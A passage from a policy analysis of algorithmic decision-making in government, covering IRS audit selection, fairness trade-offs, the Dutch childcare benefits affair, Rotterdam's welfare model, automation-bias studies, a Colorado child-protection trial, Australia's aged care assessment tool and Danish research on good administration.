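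Postal audits can also distort the data. If a taxpayer does not reply, the IRS generally disallows the credit and records a change to the return. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* found that the agency judged its selection system mainly by the "no-change rate", the share of audits that bring in no additional revenue. It also found that unanswered letters lowered this rate just as confirmed errors did. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply.

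In a hypothetical example, the agency sends 100 letters to each of two groups, and 40 returns in each group contain errors. Everyone in the first group replies, so the agency records 40 errors. In the second group, 25 of the 60 people with correct returns do not reply, perhaps because they have moved. The agency counts their returns as errors too and records 65, so the second group looks much less honest. Because the IRS uses past results to plan future audits, GAO warned that the agency could end up selecting the kinds of returns whose filers tend not to respond.

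### What the IRS did next

In a September letter to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, the IRS (2023) promised to substantially reduce mail audits of the EITC and similar credits. It had already changed how its risk scores use information about where children live, and it was preparing to test two other ways of selecting returns for audit. The Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) adds that the IRS stopped taking a fixed number of cases from one stream of returns whose make-up changes during the tax season.

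TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax, found in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) that the responsible division started 86,521 EITC audits in fiscal year 2024, down 53% from 183,607. However, the division's other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107, so its total hardly changed. Nearly all the audits it had planned were of people with incomes below $400,000, although other divisions deal with wealthier taxpayers.

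Fewer EITC audits should narrow the overall racial gap, but they don't by themselves make selection fairer. If the IRS halved the audit rate for every group of claimants, it would still audit Black claimants about three times as often as the rest. That ratio would change only if the IRS selected returns differently. One of the pilots tests a machine-learning model as a replacement for the existing rules. The other checks doubtful business expenses on returns that claim the credit. It does this by post, which could make it cheaper to audit the kind of returns that Elzayn and colleagues' model tends to select.

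TIGTA mainly criticized the IRS for setting no measurable goal for reducing the gap. The IRS planned to wait until most audits had closed and then estimate the race of the people it had audited, but it had not decided how to use the results. It agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

Staff cuts then limited what the reforms could achieve. Audits of individuals fell by 30% from fiscal 2024 to 2025, and audits of those with incomes above $400,000 fell by 27%, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*. An official quoted in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said the IRS might not deploy one model for prioritising audits because it might have nobody to carry out the audits. With fewer audits, the IRS also has fewer recent results to train its next model on.

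### Why the error rates cannot all be equal

Even if everyone agrees on the target, equal treatment can mean several things. An agency might want its flags to be right equally often in every group, to catch the same share of the guilty in every group, and to flag the same share of the innocent. In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed how these quantities constrain one another:

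FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of honest people whom the tool flags.
- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who have committed fraud.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have committed fraud.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of fraudsters whom the tool misses.

The formula follows from counting the people in a group. The number of fraudsters caught is p × (1 − FNR) times the size of the group. Multiplying this by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the number of false flags for every correct one, gives the number of honest people flagged. Dividing that by the number of honest people, (1 − p) times the size of the group, gives the false positive rate.

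Now take two groups of 10,000 people, with a tool that catches 80% of the fraud in each and whose flags are right 25% of the time, much like the invented fraud tool in the discussion of cost savings. (The groups are invented too.)

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of fraud | 2% | 6% |
| Fraudsters | 200 | 600 |
| Fraudsters caught | 160 | 480 |
| Honest people flagged | 480 | 1,440 |
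| All honest people | 9,800 | 9,400 |
| False positive rate | 4.9% | 15.3% |

Flags are right equally often in both groups, yet an honest person in group 2 is three times as likely to be flagged as an honest person in group 1. To lower group 2's false positive rate to 4.9% while still catching 80% of its fraud, the agency would need a tool whose flags were right 51% of the time in that group. If it can't build one, it could raise the score required to flag someone in group 2, but it would then miss more of that group's fraud.

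This proves that, if base rates differ and the tool makes some false accusations and catches some fraud, the three rates can't all be equal across groups. It doesn't show which rate an agency should allow to differ, or that any particular gap is unavoidable. A more accurate tool can reduce false positives in both groups.

The arithmetic also doesn't prove that base rates really differ. Suppose 8% of both groups commit fraud, but the agency has investigated a random quarter of group 1 and three-quarters of group 2, and recorded everyone else as honest. Its records will show fraud rates of 2% and 6%. The arithmetic is just as correct for these figures, but the difference between them comes entirely from how much of each group the agency investigated. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe the same problem in predictive policing, where sending more officers to a neighbourhood produces more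 arrests there whatever the true crime rate, and the arrests then go into the data for the next model.

Random checks, like the IRS's research audits, are the best protection against this. But even an accurate base rate depends on what the agency decides to count. Among EITC claimants, wrongly claimed children are more common for Black taxpayers, while very large underreporting of business income is more common for non-Black taxpayers. The agency's choice of target therefore determines which group has the higher p.

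### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The algorithm used in the Dutch childcare benefits affair discriminated, but much of the harm came from the law and from the officials who enforced it.

Parents received the benefit in advance and had to pay part of their childcare bill themselves. The tax authority's benefits office interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share were entitled to nothing. In a hypothetical case, a mother who had received €10,000 and could not account for €500 of her own contribution could owe the whole €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this reading until October 2019.

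Officials on an anti-fraud team made matters worse by treating parents as suspects because they used a childminding agency that the team suspected. The National Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the authority had been disproportionately harsh on 232 families who used one such agency, stopping their benefit before establishing whether they had done anything wrong. Officials also judged, often on thin evidence, that many parents had acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred those parents from an ordinary repayment plan.

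The risk model had a narrower role. From 2013 it scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Until 2018, one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. The office needed to know whether a parent lived in the country legally, which does not require Dutch nationality.

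So the model influenced whom officials checked, but it did not make parents repay the full benefit or label them fraudsters. Under a milder law, a parent with a high score might have faced some paperwork and a small correction. Without the model, officials could still have ruined families, as they did by pursuing whole childminding agencies. But the model made applicants without Dutch nationality more likely to face the all-or-nothing rule. A parliamentary committee blamed the government, parliament and the courts in its December 2020 report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), and the government resigned the following month.

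### Rotterdam's welfare recipients

Rotterdam used a model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate from 2017 to 2021. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the model and published an analysis with *WIRED* in 2023. City staff had trained the model on 12,707 earlier investigations, and it used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, command of Dutch and caseworkers' impressions. Officials' judgements therefore entered the model through both the choice of past investigations and the notes in the files.

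*The Digital Welfare State*, Kersing's 2026 doctoral thesis, examines the city's welfare administration more broadly, through benefit recipients, frontline workers, local politicians and the rules they work under. Dutch municipalities took over more responsibility for welfare in 2015 and had to provide it more cheaply. A coalition of consultants, companies and municipal innovation departments promoted data as the answer. Supporters considered data objective and hoped that relying on it would remove the bias in frontline workers' judgements.

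Kersing argues that this claim of objectivity hides political choices in the design of the technology, and that weak rules risk making discrimination normal. For example, a model trained on old investigations will tend to reproduce the suspicions of whoever chose the cases, but its output looks neutral because it is a number.

The thesis opens with Mrs Ceylan, who told a city council committee in December 2021 that welfare benefits seemed like a trap. She described three municipal employees turning her home upside down, including the laundry basket, and asked for full access to the data the city held about her. Because the thesis is qualitative, it can't establish how often the city suspected people wrongly or whether the model made this more common. Mrs Ceylan's complaint is also partly about human inspectors. But it does show that the harm from a false positive isn't only financial, since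 an investigation can be humiliating even when it finds nothing. Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer model for the same task.

### The case against predictive optimisation

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan make a more general argument in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They use the term for systems that apply machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and make decisions about those individuals on that basis. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

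1. Developers justify these systems by promising accuracy, fairness and efficiency.
2. Seven problems recur across very different uses and undermine those promises.
3. The problems come from the approach itself, so technical improvements to a particular model won't reliably remove them.
4. An agency should therefore presume that such a system is illegitimate unless its developers can show how it avoids the problems.

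The tax audits and the Dutch cases illustrate four of the seven problems. What an agency can measure, such as an overclaimed credit, may not be what it cares about. The training data may not represent the people to whom the agency applies the model. The model may be more accurate for some groups than for others in ways that adjusting the algorithm can't fix. People may be unable to contest a decision effectively. The other three problems are that an accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision, that nobody can predict people's lives very accurately, and that people change their behaviour once they know what the model rewards.

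The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is only partly convincing. Elzayn and colleagues changed the target and found more unpaid tax while reversing the racial gap, so redesign can make a large difference. The seven problems also don't affect every tool equally. An audit model estimates whether an already filed return is wrong, which strictly falls outside the definition. That may be easier than predicting whether a parent will neglect a child two years from now.

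The usual reply is that officials are biased too, so algorithms should be compared with them rather than with an ideal decision-maker. The Dutch grants officers, for example, gave women less money because women could supposedly sew. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, compared New York judges' decisions about whom to jail before trial with an algorithm's. In the paper's simulation, the algorithm could jail up to 42% fewer defendants without any increase in crime, and it could reduce crime or jailing while also reducing racial disparities. This shows that judges deciding alone jail more people or allow more crime than necessary, though not that they would follow an algorithm's advice.

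The reply is strong against anyone who would reject a model simply because it makes biased errors. It is weaker against the fourth premise, because someone still has to make the comparison. Instead of using a model or relying on unaided officials, an agency could also choose cases by lottery, apply a simple published rule, or make the form easier so that fewer people get it wrong.

A fair test would give investigators a mix of cases, some chosen by the model, some by experienced officials and some at random, without telling them how each case was chosen. The random cases would show how common errors are in each group. The others would show whether the model or the officials found more errors, and how many honest people each selected from each group.

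## Consistent decisions against professional judgement

An agency that automates its decisions to remove favouritism may end up with a rule that allows no exceptions. The officers who used to decide Dutch student grants could be kind to one applicant and arbitrary with another. The all-or-nothing rule in the Dutch childcare benefits affair was consistent but too rigid.

The case for consistency is that people in the same position should get the same result. If two claimants with the same income get different amounts because one saw a more lenient caseworker, neither the law nor their needs explain the difference. Discretion also tends to reward people who argue well or who remind the official of a friend. And a claimant who knows a fixed rule can predict the result and spot a mistake.

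The argument for discretion is that nobody who writes a rule can foresee every case it will cover. Rules use facts that are easy to check, such as a bank balance, as proxies for what the legislature cares about, such as whether someone can afford the rent. These proxies are usually but not always accurate.

### A claimant just over the limit

Suppose a housing benefit scheme excludes anyone with more than €10,000 in savings, on the grounds that they can pay their own rent. One claimant has €13,000, but €12,000 of it is an insurance payment for her wheelchair-adapted car, which burned out last month. She will spend that money as soon as a garage has converted a new one. The rule excludes her even though she will have only €1,000 left for rent, so applying it to her does not serve its purpose.

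Software that applies the limit will refuse her. A defender of consistency can defend this as treating her like everyone else with €13,000, but the agency can't work out which cases are alike from the principle of treating like cases alike. She resembles a man with €13,000 saved for retirement if the bank balance matters, but someone with €1,000 if the ability to pay rent matters.

A caseworker with discretion could exempt her from the limit, but would also have discretion over everyone else's claim. Suppose the limit excludes 1,000 people a year, including 50 hard cases like hers. Caseworkers exempt 40 of the 50, but also 60 of the 950 ordinary savers, perhaps because those people wrote persuasive letters.

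| | Strict rule | Discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cases wrongly refused | 50 | 10 |
| Ordinary savers wrongly exempted | 0 | 60 |
| Total mistakes | 50 | 70 |

Discretion produces more mistakes here, but less serious ones. It exempts 40 hard cases that would otherwise be refused, but also wrongly exempts 60 ordinary savers, so it is worth having if wrongly refusing a hard case is more than 1.5 times as bad as wrongly exempting an ordinary saver. That seems likely if the claimant might lose her home or her car. If caseworkers recognised only 20 of the hard cases, a wrongful refusal would have to be more than 3 times as bad. The count also leaves out an unfairness, since the agency refuses 890 ordinary savers who are in the same position as the 60 it exempts.

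The agency could instead amend the rule so that insurance payments don't count for the first six months. Software could then apply the exception to everyone, including people who would never have thought to ask. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and if no official reads the claimant's letter, the people who write the rules may never hear of it. The next hard case will also be different, such as a man looking after his sister's money.

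### Replacing judgement or informing it

An agency can use the same risk score to replace an official's judgement (automation) or to inform it (augmentation). The agency has automated the decision if a high score stops a payment, but not if an official reads the score alongside the rest of the file and then decides.

Pressure to save money favours automation. In the earlier invented example, replacing the official cut the cost of a decision from €40 to €4. If the software only advises the official, the agency pays €44 for both, and it saves money only if the advice cuts the official's time by more than 10%. Augmentation may still be the better choice if it improves decisions, but that benefit often goes to claimants or another agency's budget.

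The pressure continues after an agency chooses augmentation. Managers can keep increasing caseloads until officials only have time to click "accept", like the Dutch grants officers who in practice just pressed a button.

New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development uses a tool that sorts clients into five streams of support, from light to intensive. It is one of two tools discussed in *Exploring Public Sector Managers’ Motivations in Deploying Decision Support Tools*, for which Chris McIntyre interviewed 13 senior managers, most of them from the ministry. One manager explained that staff could not sort clients by hand because there were 250,000 of them, with thousands more arriving each month. The sorting is automatic, but case managers can recommend a different stream for later appointments.

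The other tool, which the ministry began testing in July 2018, lists the services for which a client qualifies. Case managers had often referred everyone to the few services they knew. They still choose services with the client, but now from a complete list. This probably makes referrals more consistent while preserving professional judgement, so the two aims don't always conflict.

The managers said they wanted to support frontline workers' discretion, and McIntyre found little sign that they meant to use the tools to control staff. The ministry's budget may help explain this. Only about 5% of its spending went on running the ministry and the rest went on benefits and services, so managers could hope to save far more by getting people into work sooner than by cutting case managers. But managers are not impartial about their own motives, and McIntyre did not set out to ask case managers how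 the tools had affected their work.

For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), Devansh Saxena and Shion Guha spent two years observing frontline staff at a US child welfare agency. Caseworkers had to collect information to feed the algorithms and do extra work to repair the disruption the tools caused. Saxena and Guha conclude that faults in the tools made decisions inconsistent and unreliable, which is the opposite of what such tools are for. One simple tool did lead to better outcomes, but only after the agency had invested heavily in the conditions for using it properly. The same problems could arise in the New Zealand managers' offices, even if the managers are sincere, because a tool meant to support judgement can take up the time staff need to exercise it.

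### Do officials follow the advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a computer despite evidence that it is wrong, or to stop looking for such evidence. Researchers first documented it in fields such as aviation and healthcare. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow advice when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. Either would undermine the human review that many countries require by law, because that review relies on officials to catch the computer's mistakes.

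Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tested for both in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance, supposedly with 95% accuracy. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe. Some read that an algorithm had produced the score, and others read that consultants had produced it. In the second and third studies, the lowest-scoring teacher had either a Dutch or a Moroccan surname.

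| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 605 citizens | 904 citizens | 1,345 civil servants |
| Date | February 2020 | March 2020 | February 2021 |
| Followed the algorithm's score | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Followed the consultants' score | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Followed the score against a teacher with a Dutch name | – | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Followed the score against a teacher with a Moroccan name | – | 12.3% | 5.0% |

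The last two rows cover only participants of Dutch descent, 792 in the second study and 1,203 in the third.

None of the studies found automation bias. The civil servants were less willing to follow an algorithm than a consultant, probably because the survey took place weeks after the childcare benefits affair brought down the government. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

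The evidence for selective adherence is weak. The gap between the two names in the second study is significant at the 5% level only with a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which ignores the possibility of an effect in the other direction. A two-sided test gives p = 0.083. Most of the gap came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. They followed it 6.2% of the time against a Dutch name and 12.9% against a Moroccan one, compared with 10.6% and 11.6% for participants who thought an algorithm had produced it. The samples were too small to establish that the two kinds of advice differ. In the third study, the gap reversed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but testing it would require repeating the study when the scandal is less prominent.

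The task was also easier than most casework. The evidence against the score was in the same table as the score, and participants had only three teachers to compare. A caseworker with sixty files has to look for contrary evidence and may not do so. Overriding a score is also not always good judgement. If this one really was 95% accurate, the large majority who rejected it may have let the wrong teacher go.

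In *'Just Like I Thought'* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found instead that Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations from a mock predictive policing system when these agreed with their own intuition. Explaining the recommendations made no difference. Officers like these would be a good safeguard against a faulty tool, but a fair tool would do little to correct their own biases.

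Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services at four sites in the UK and the US about how they fit an algorithmic tool into their work. Nine combined the tool with their own judgement, five ignored it and one deferred to it. Two people are counted twice because they did different things in different situations. Some of the answers are hypothetical, because staff at two of the sites were not yet using the tool in their daily work.

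Practitioners who combined the tool with their own judgement often used it as a check. One would review a case they had decided needed no response if they then saw a risk score of 20. Those who ignored the tool tended to know little about it, and some wrongly believed that it could not take case notes into account. Others ignored it because of past experience. One had visited a school to discuss a child whom the tool had flagged as high risk, and was told that the child had died.

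Snow also described a boy whom the tool rated as low risk, apart from poor school attendance. A week earlier, staff had wrongly closed an almost identical case in which the child was being abused. Several practitioners said they would now be more cautious with the boy. Snow calls this recall bias, and found signs of bias in seven of the nine people who combined the tool with their judgement. The label is debatable, because a mistake in an almost identical case is real information. But the boy's treatment then depends on whether his case comes in before or after the other child's, which is the kind of inconsistency these tools are supposed to remove.

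### A randomised trial in child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested whether advice improves real decisions, which interviews and invented school boards can't show. The trial took place in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings to discuss new reports of child abuse and neglect. The teams can investigate only some of the families, and they investigated about 30% of reports during the trial.

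The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of being placed in foster care within two years. A score of 20 meant a 48% chance. The score relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection, nearly all of which the team could look up for itself. It did not take the new allegation into account, so the team always had important information that the tool did not use. Managers encouraged staff to look at the score but left the decision to them.

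From November 2020 to March 2022, the software showed the scores for a random selection of families and hid them for the rest. The trial covered 4,681 children. When teams could see a score, they wrote it down at least 73% of the time. Grimon and Mills then linked the children to statewide hospital records so that they would not have to judge the child-protection agency by its own files.

Children whose scores were visible had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.068). All six kinds of hospital visit that Grimon and Mills associated with maltreatment were also less common among these children, and an index combining them was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). They chose the six measures before the trial, but had not decided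 how to combine them. The tool probably reduced harm, but it is uncertain by how much.

The results on disparities are even less certain. Without the tool, girls, Black and Hispanic children, and children from low-income families did worse on the index than other children. With it, the estimated gaps shrank by 50–80%, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, but it was caused by a software error.

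Teams without the tool also investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than other children. When teams could see the scores, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children. This is encouraging for anyone worried about biased tools, but the trial included only about 170 Black children. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) provides some supporting evidence from a similar tool in Pennsylvania. Grimon and Mills cite an earlier version as finding smaller racial disparities, with less clear effects on children's welfare. Vaithianathan also led the team that built the Colorado tool.

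The teams got these results by choosing better which families to investigate, rather than by following the scores. They investigated no more families than before, and no more of the high-scoring ones. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%, and the children whose families the teams decided not to investigate went on to suffer less harm, as measured by the hospital index.

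Grimon and Mills think the score saved staff the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus on what had changed. Teams that could see it were slightly more likely to write about siblings and custody, and to use words such as "new" and "prior". Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes included uncertain language. The score might also have worked simply by reminding the team to think about the family's past. Showing some teams a short written history without a number would help distinguish between the two explanations.

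The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, partly because state law requires some allegations to be investigated regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, teams with the tool did slightly better than the algorithm alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore good evidence that these teams decided better with the tool than without it, but weaker evidence that they decided better than the tool would have alone. It also doesn't show that decisions became more consistent, because no two teams considered the same report.

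The county's accounts would show little of this benefit, since team discussions did not get noticeably shorter. If about 20 fewer children suffered maltreatment, as Grimon and Mills assume, the public would save at least $1.25 million, compared with about $280,000 for developing and running the tool over two years. The saving is uncertain because, as they accept, many of the children may already have been victims. Any saving would appear in the budgets for special education, criminal justice and health care. A child-protection manager with a target for staff costs would have more reason to buy a tool that replaced the morning meeting.

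### Aged care in Australia

Australia has gone further in automating decisions about how much help older people get at home. Its Support at Home programme has eight levels of funding for ongoing care. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, which works out the level. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm, and HelloCare (2025) reports that the health department insists it is not AI.

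Guidance from May 2025 allowed assessors to adjust the tool's result, but they lost that power on 1 November 2025. An official called a delegate still makes the formal decision, but must set the level by the methods laid down in the rules, according to an internal email in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). When an MP asked whether this was "robo aged care", the minister replied that the algorithm did not replace assessors' input. HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026) reports that workers disputed this. Both sides have a point, because assessors supply the answers that determine the level but cannot change a level they think is wrong.

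There is a reasonable case for such a rule. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* notes that such systems are meant to be more consistent, efficient and fair than fallible human judgement. Two assessors who can adjust the result may give the same person different levels, and an assessor who has just spent an hour in someone's living room may find it hard to be strict. But Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that the tool combines 11 instruments, each with its own error rate, and that no study has examined how well the assessments predict the services people turn out to need. Without such a study, the government cannot show that the tool's results are correct, only that they are consistent.

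A fixed formula gives the government more control over what care costs. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence to a Senate inquiry that officials decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. The timing fits a financial motive but doesn't prove one. Saving on staff can't be the main explanation, because the government still pays for the assessors and awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts for assessments in December 2024.

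| When | What staff can do if the level looks wrong |
|---|---|
| Under the May 2025 guidance | Adjust the result |
| From 1 November 2025 | Not change it |
| From 29 June 2026 | Send the assessment back, correct the answers and let the tool recalculate |
| From January 2027 (expected) | Use a review for exceptional circumstances |

The June change helps when an assessor has left something out. Previously, nobody could edit a finished assessment, even to correct an obvious slip. Now a delegate can return it and see the original result alongside the new one. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* quotes Professor Kathy Eagar, a prominent critic of the tool, who calls this a "potential workaround". The change doesn't help if the answers are right but the level is still too low. Assessors may then be tempted to change accurate answers until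 the level looks right, which would bring discretion back in a form that is hard to check. Another change on the same date, described in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 7* (2026), only moved delegates' approval of assessments for a separate home support programme from a manual process into the system.

Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that requests for review have risen almost sixfold. Some of that rise could reflect confusion about a new programme. A campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, describes someone with a brain tumour who went from level 3 of 4 under the old system to level 3 of 8 under the new one, and could no longer afford the physiotherapy that kept them walking. One account can't show how often the tool is wrong, but an assessor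 who agreed with this family could not have raised the level.

Official criticism has grown. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). In November a Senate committee called for immediate changes to the law so that assessors can override the tool (Yesil, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, 2026). In June the opposition had already backed a bill to allow this (HelloCare, *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule*, 2026). According to the petition, the Senate has passed the bill but the government is blocking it in the lower house.

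The government's planned review for exceptional circumstances would help someone like the claimant with the insurance payment, whose situation the people who wrote the rule did not foresee. It would do much less to correct a scoring fault that gives thousands of people too low a level, because none of those cases would be exceptional.

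## Efficient decisions against reasons and accountability

Australia's aged care tool sets the same funding level whenever assessors enter the same answers, but public agencies owe people more than consistency. The rules and norms for how agencies should make decisions are usually called good administration. Roehl (2023), in *Automated decision-making and good administration*, explains that these rules and norms aim to make decisions both correct and legitimate. Some writers also see them as a counterweight to an agency's power, since the agency interprets the law, employs the experts and can impose penalties.

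The details vary between countries, but four requirements are common. A decision needs a basis in law, and the agency has to give its reasons. Before an unfavourable decision, the person affected should have a chance to comment, which lawyers call a hearing even if it is only an exchange of letters. Someone also has to answer for the result.

### A correct refusal that fails all four tests

Suppose the law denies housing benefit to anyone whose average income over the past 12 months was above €1,500 a month. A man whose average was €1,620 applies, and the agency's software correctly refuses him within a minute. (The man, the scheme and the figures are invented.)

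| Requirement | What happened |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | The software averaged his last 3 months instead of 12, because the vendor built it that way. Both averages happen to be above the limit. |
| Reasons | The letter says only that he does not meet the conditions. |
| Hearing | Nobody showed him the income data before the refusal. |
| Someone answerable | The caseworker blames the software, the IT unit blames the vendor, and the vendor says the agency approved the design. |

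He would have been refused anyway, but the failures still matter to him. He can't tell that the decision is right, so he may spend months on a hopeless appeal. They matter even more to the next applicant, whose income is above the limit over 3 months but below it over 12. She will get the same letter, which won't reveal the mistake. Jonk and Iren (2021) point out in *Governance and Communication of Algorithmic Decision Making* that objections and appeals work only if the government can explain what the algorithm did and why. The legal basis matters for the same reason. Robodebt was unlawful because its averages were not what the benefits law required the department to assess.

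Three of the four failures would be fairly easy to fix. Providing a hearing is harder, because waiting two weeks for the man's comments would remove most of the advantage of a one-minute decision. But the agency needs to hear only from people it is about to refuse. If it refuses a fifth of applicants, the rest can still get an answer in a minute.

### What 43 Danish insiders expected

Between July 2018 and April 2019, Roehl interviewed 43 people with experience of automated decisions in Danish government: 11 senior officials, 17 middle managers and 15 consultants. Roehl asked them what came to mind about automation and good administration, and grouped their answers under six values.

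| Value | Possible gain | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Carefulness | Fewer errors, equal treatment | Faulty data, lost discretion |
| Respect for individual rights | Fewer officials see personal files | Surveillance of whole groups |
| Professionalism | Closer checks on quality | Too much authority for IT suppliers |
| Trustworthiness | Clearer, more predictable decisions | Decisions nobody can explain |
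| Responsiveness | More attention to what users find difficult | No official to talk to, unusual cases mishandled |
| Empowerment | Personalised advice | People who can't use digital services lose out |

The interviews suggested that automation could help most with carefulness, and that individual rights and responsiveness were most at risk. But automation's help with carefulness had limits. One senior official recalled that the designers of a "job reward" scheme had based its calculations on the national income database, although they knew the data were sometimes wrong.

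Some interviewees thought officials had discretion only because the legislature had failed to define a term such as "partner", and that automation would force someone to define it. That is an improvement if the legislature does so. But if a programmer does it, someone whom few others check is making an important legal choice, which is what Bovens and Zouridis worried about.

Roehl concludes that the risks will tend to occur unless managers prevent them, while the benefits take deliberate effort to achieve. This conclusion is based on what insiders believed, not on measured results. Roehl interviewed no citizens or frontline workers, and the consultants had a commercial interest in automation.

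### Four Danish systems

Roehl and Crompvoets (2025), in *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, studied how agencies handled these problems in sickness benefits, help for long-term sick people returning to work, farm subsidies, and property valuations for tax. Between October 2019 and December 2020 they conducted 60 interviews, collected documents and watched staff at work. In every area except the return-to-work service, software made 70–80% of decisions without an official.

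Legal and public pressure helped bring in two of the systems. The municipalities were replacing their sickness benefit software mainly to comply with procurement law, but also to become more efficient. The tax authorities were introducing the property system after a scandal in which neighbouring homes had received very different valuations.

Roehl and Crompvoets identify six ways in which automation affects good administration.

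| Relation | What they found |
|---|---|
| Giving accurate and comprehensible reasons | Letters were formally complete but sometimes unreadable |
| Informing people's expectations | Two of the four systems let people see data or provisional results |
| Combining knowledge of the system with knowledge of people's lives | Staff mostly saw cases through the screen |
| Achieving effective oversight | Managers could count decisions but struggled to judge their quality |
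| Continuously ensuring quality | One system checked every decision, while another had only simple technical controls |
| Managing high complexity | Small changes elsewhere could cause wrong decisions |

A complete explanation can be useless to the person who receives it. The farm subsidy letters often had 10–15 pages of detailed text and maps, which an average farmer could hardly follow. The property system used more than 100 pieces of data about each home, but its designers planned a shorter letter. It would compare the home with 15 nearby properties, show the most important differences, and direct the owner to a website for the rest.

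Managers were often unsure who was responsible for automated decisions. Some assumed it was the IT unit. Roehl and Crompvoets found no official document that divided responsibility for oversight. In the sickness benefits case, one head of department did not know how to check the quality of decisions made entirely by software, and wondered whether managers had to.

Responsibility is even harder to trace when agencies share data. The sickness benefit software received salary information from the tax authority, which used codes to mark different types of salary. The tax authority sometimes changed these codes without clear warning, so the software got missing or wrong figures. A municipality could then make a wrong decision because of a technical change it had not heard about, and it was legally responsible for that decision.

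Two of the four systems were still being introduced, so the study can't show how well the property letters worked. It also didn't ask farmers or homeowners which explanations they understood.

### When explanation costs accuracy

The head of a department working on the property valuations told Roehl and Crompvoets that more aggressive machine learning would have given better results, but that the agency had chosen a method it could explain. Several of Roehl's interviewees also said they avoided machine learning in fully automated decisions because of the duty to give reasons. Neither study reports how much accuracy the agencies gave up.

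When an agency uses ordinary records to predict people's lives, a complex model is often only slightly more accurate than a simple one. In the German jobseeker study, a decision tree that fitted on one page found only slightly fewer of the people in greatest need than a complex model did. For *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave 160 teams thousands of facts about each of several thousand families and asked them to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades or an eviction. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than a simple model with four variables.

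An agency should build a simple model first, then test it and a complex one on the same new cases. If the complex model is clearly better, the agency still has to ask how many of its mistakes people will be able to correct.

Complex models have a much bigger advantage with images. The Danish farm subsidy agency uses satellite pictures to check what farmers are growing, and nobody could write a short list of rules for recognising rye from pixels. The agency can still give the farmer a reason without explaining the pixels. If the reason is "There is no rye on this field", the farmer can check it by looking at the field and can answer with a photograph.

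A fraud score is different because it isn't a claim about any particular fact. A claimant can't disprove that people like her have a 12% chance of an error. If the score only leads an official to open her file, the official can look for a fact and base the decision on that. If the score itself stops her payments, the decision isn't based on any such fact, and a fluent letter from a language model will only hide that from her.

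### When openness helps people cheat

The case for keeping a risk model secret depends on which inputs a claimant can change, as in the earlier examples of her job description and her employer's wage reports.

| What the model uses | What a claimant could do if the agency published it |
|---|---|
| Her own description of her job | Change it at no cost |
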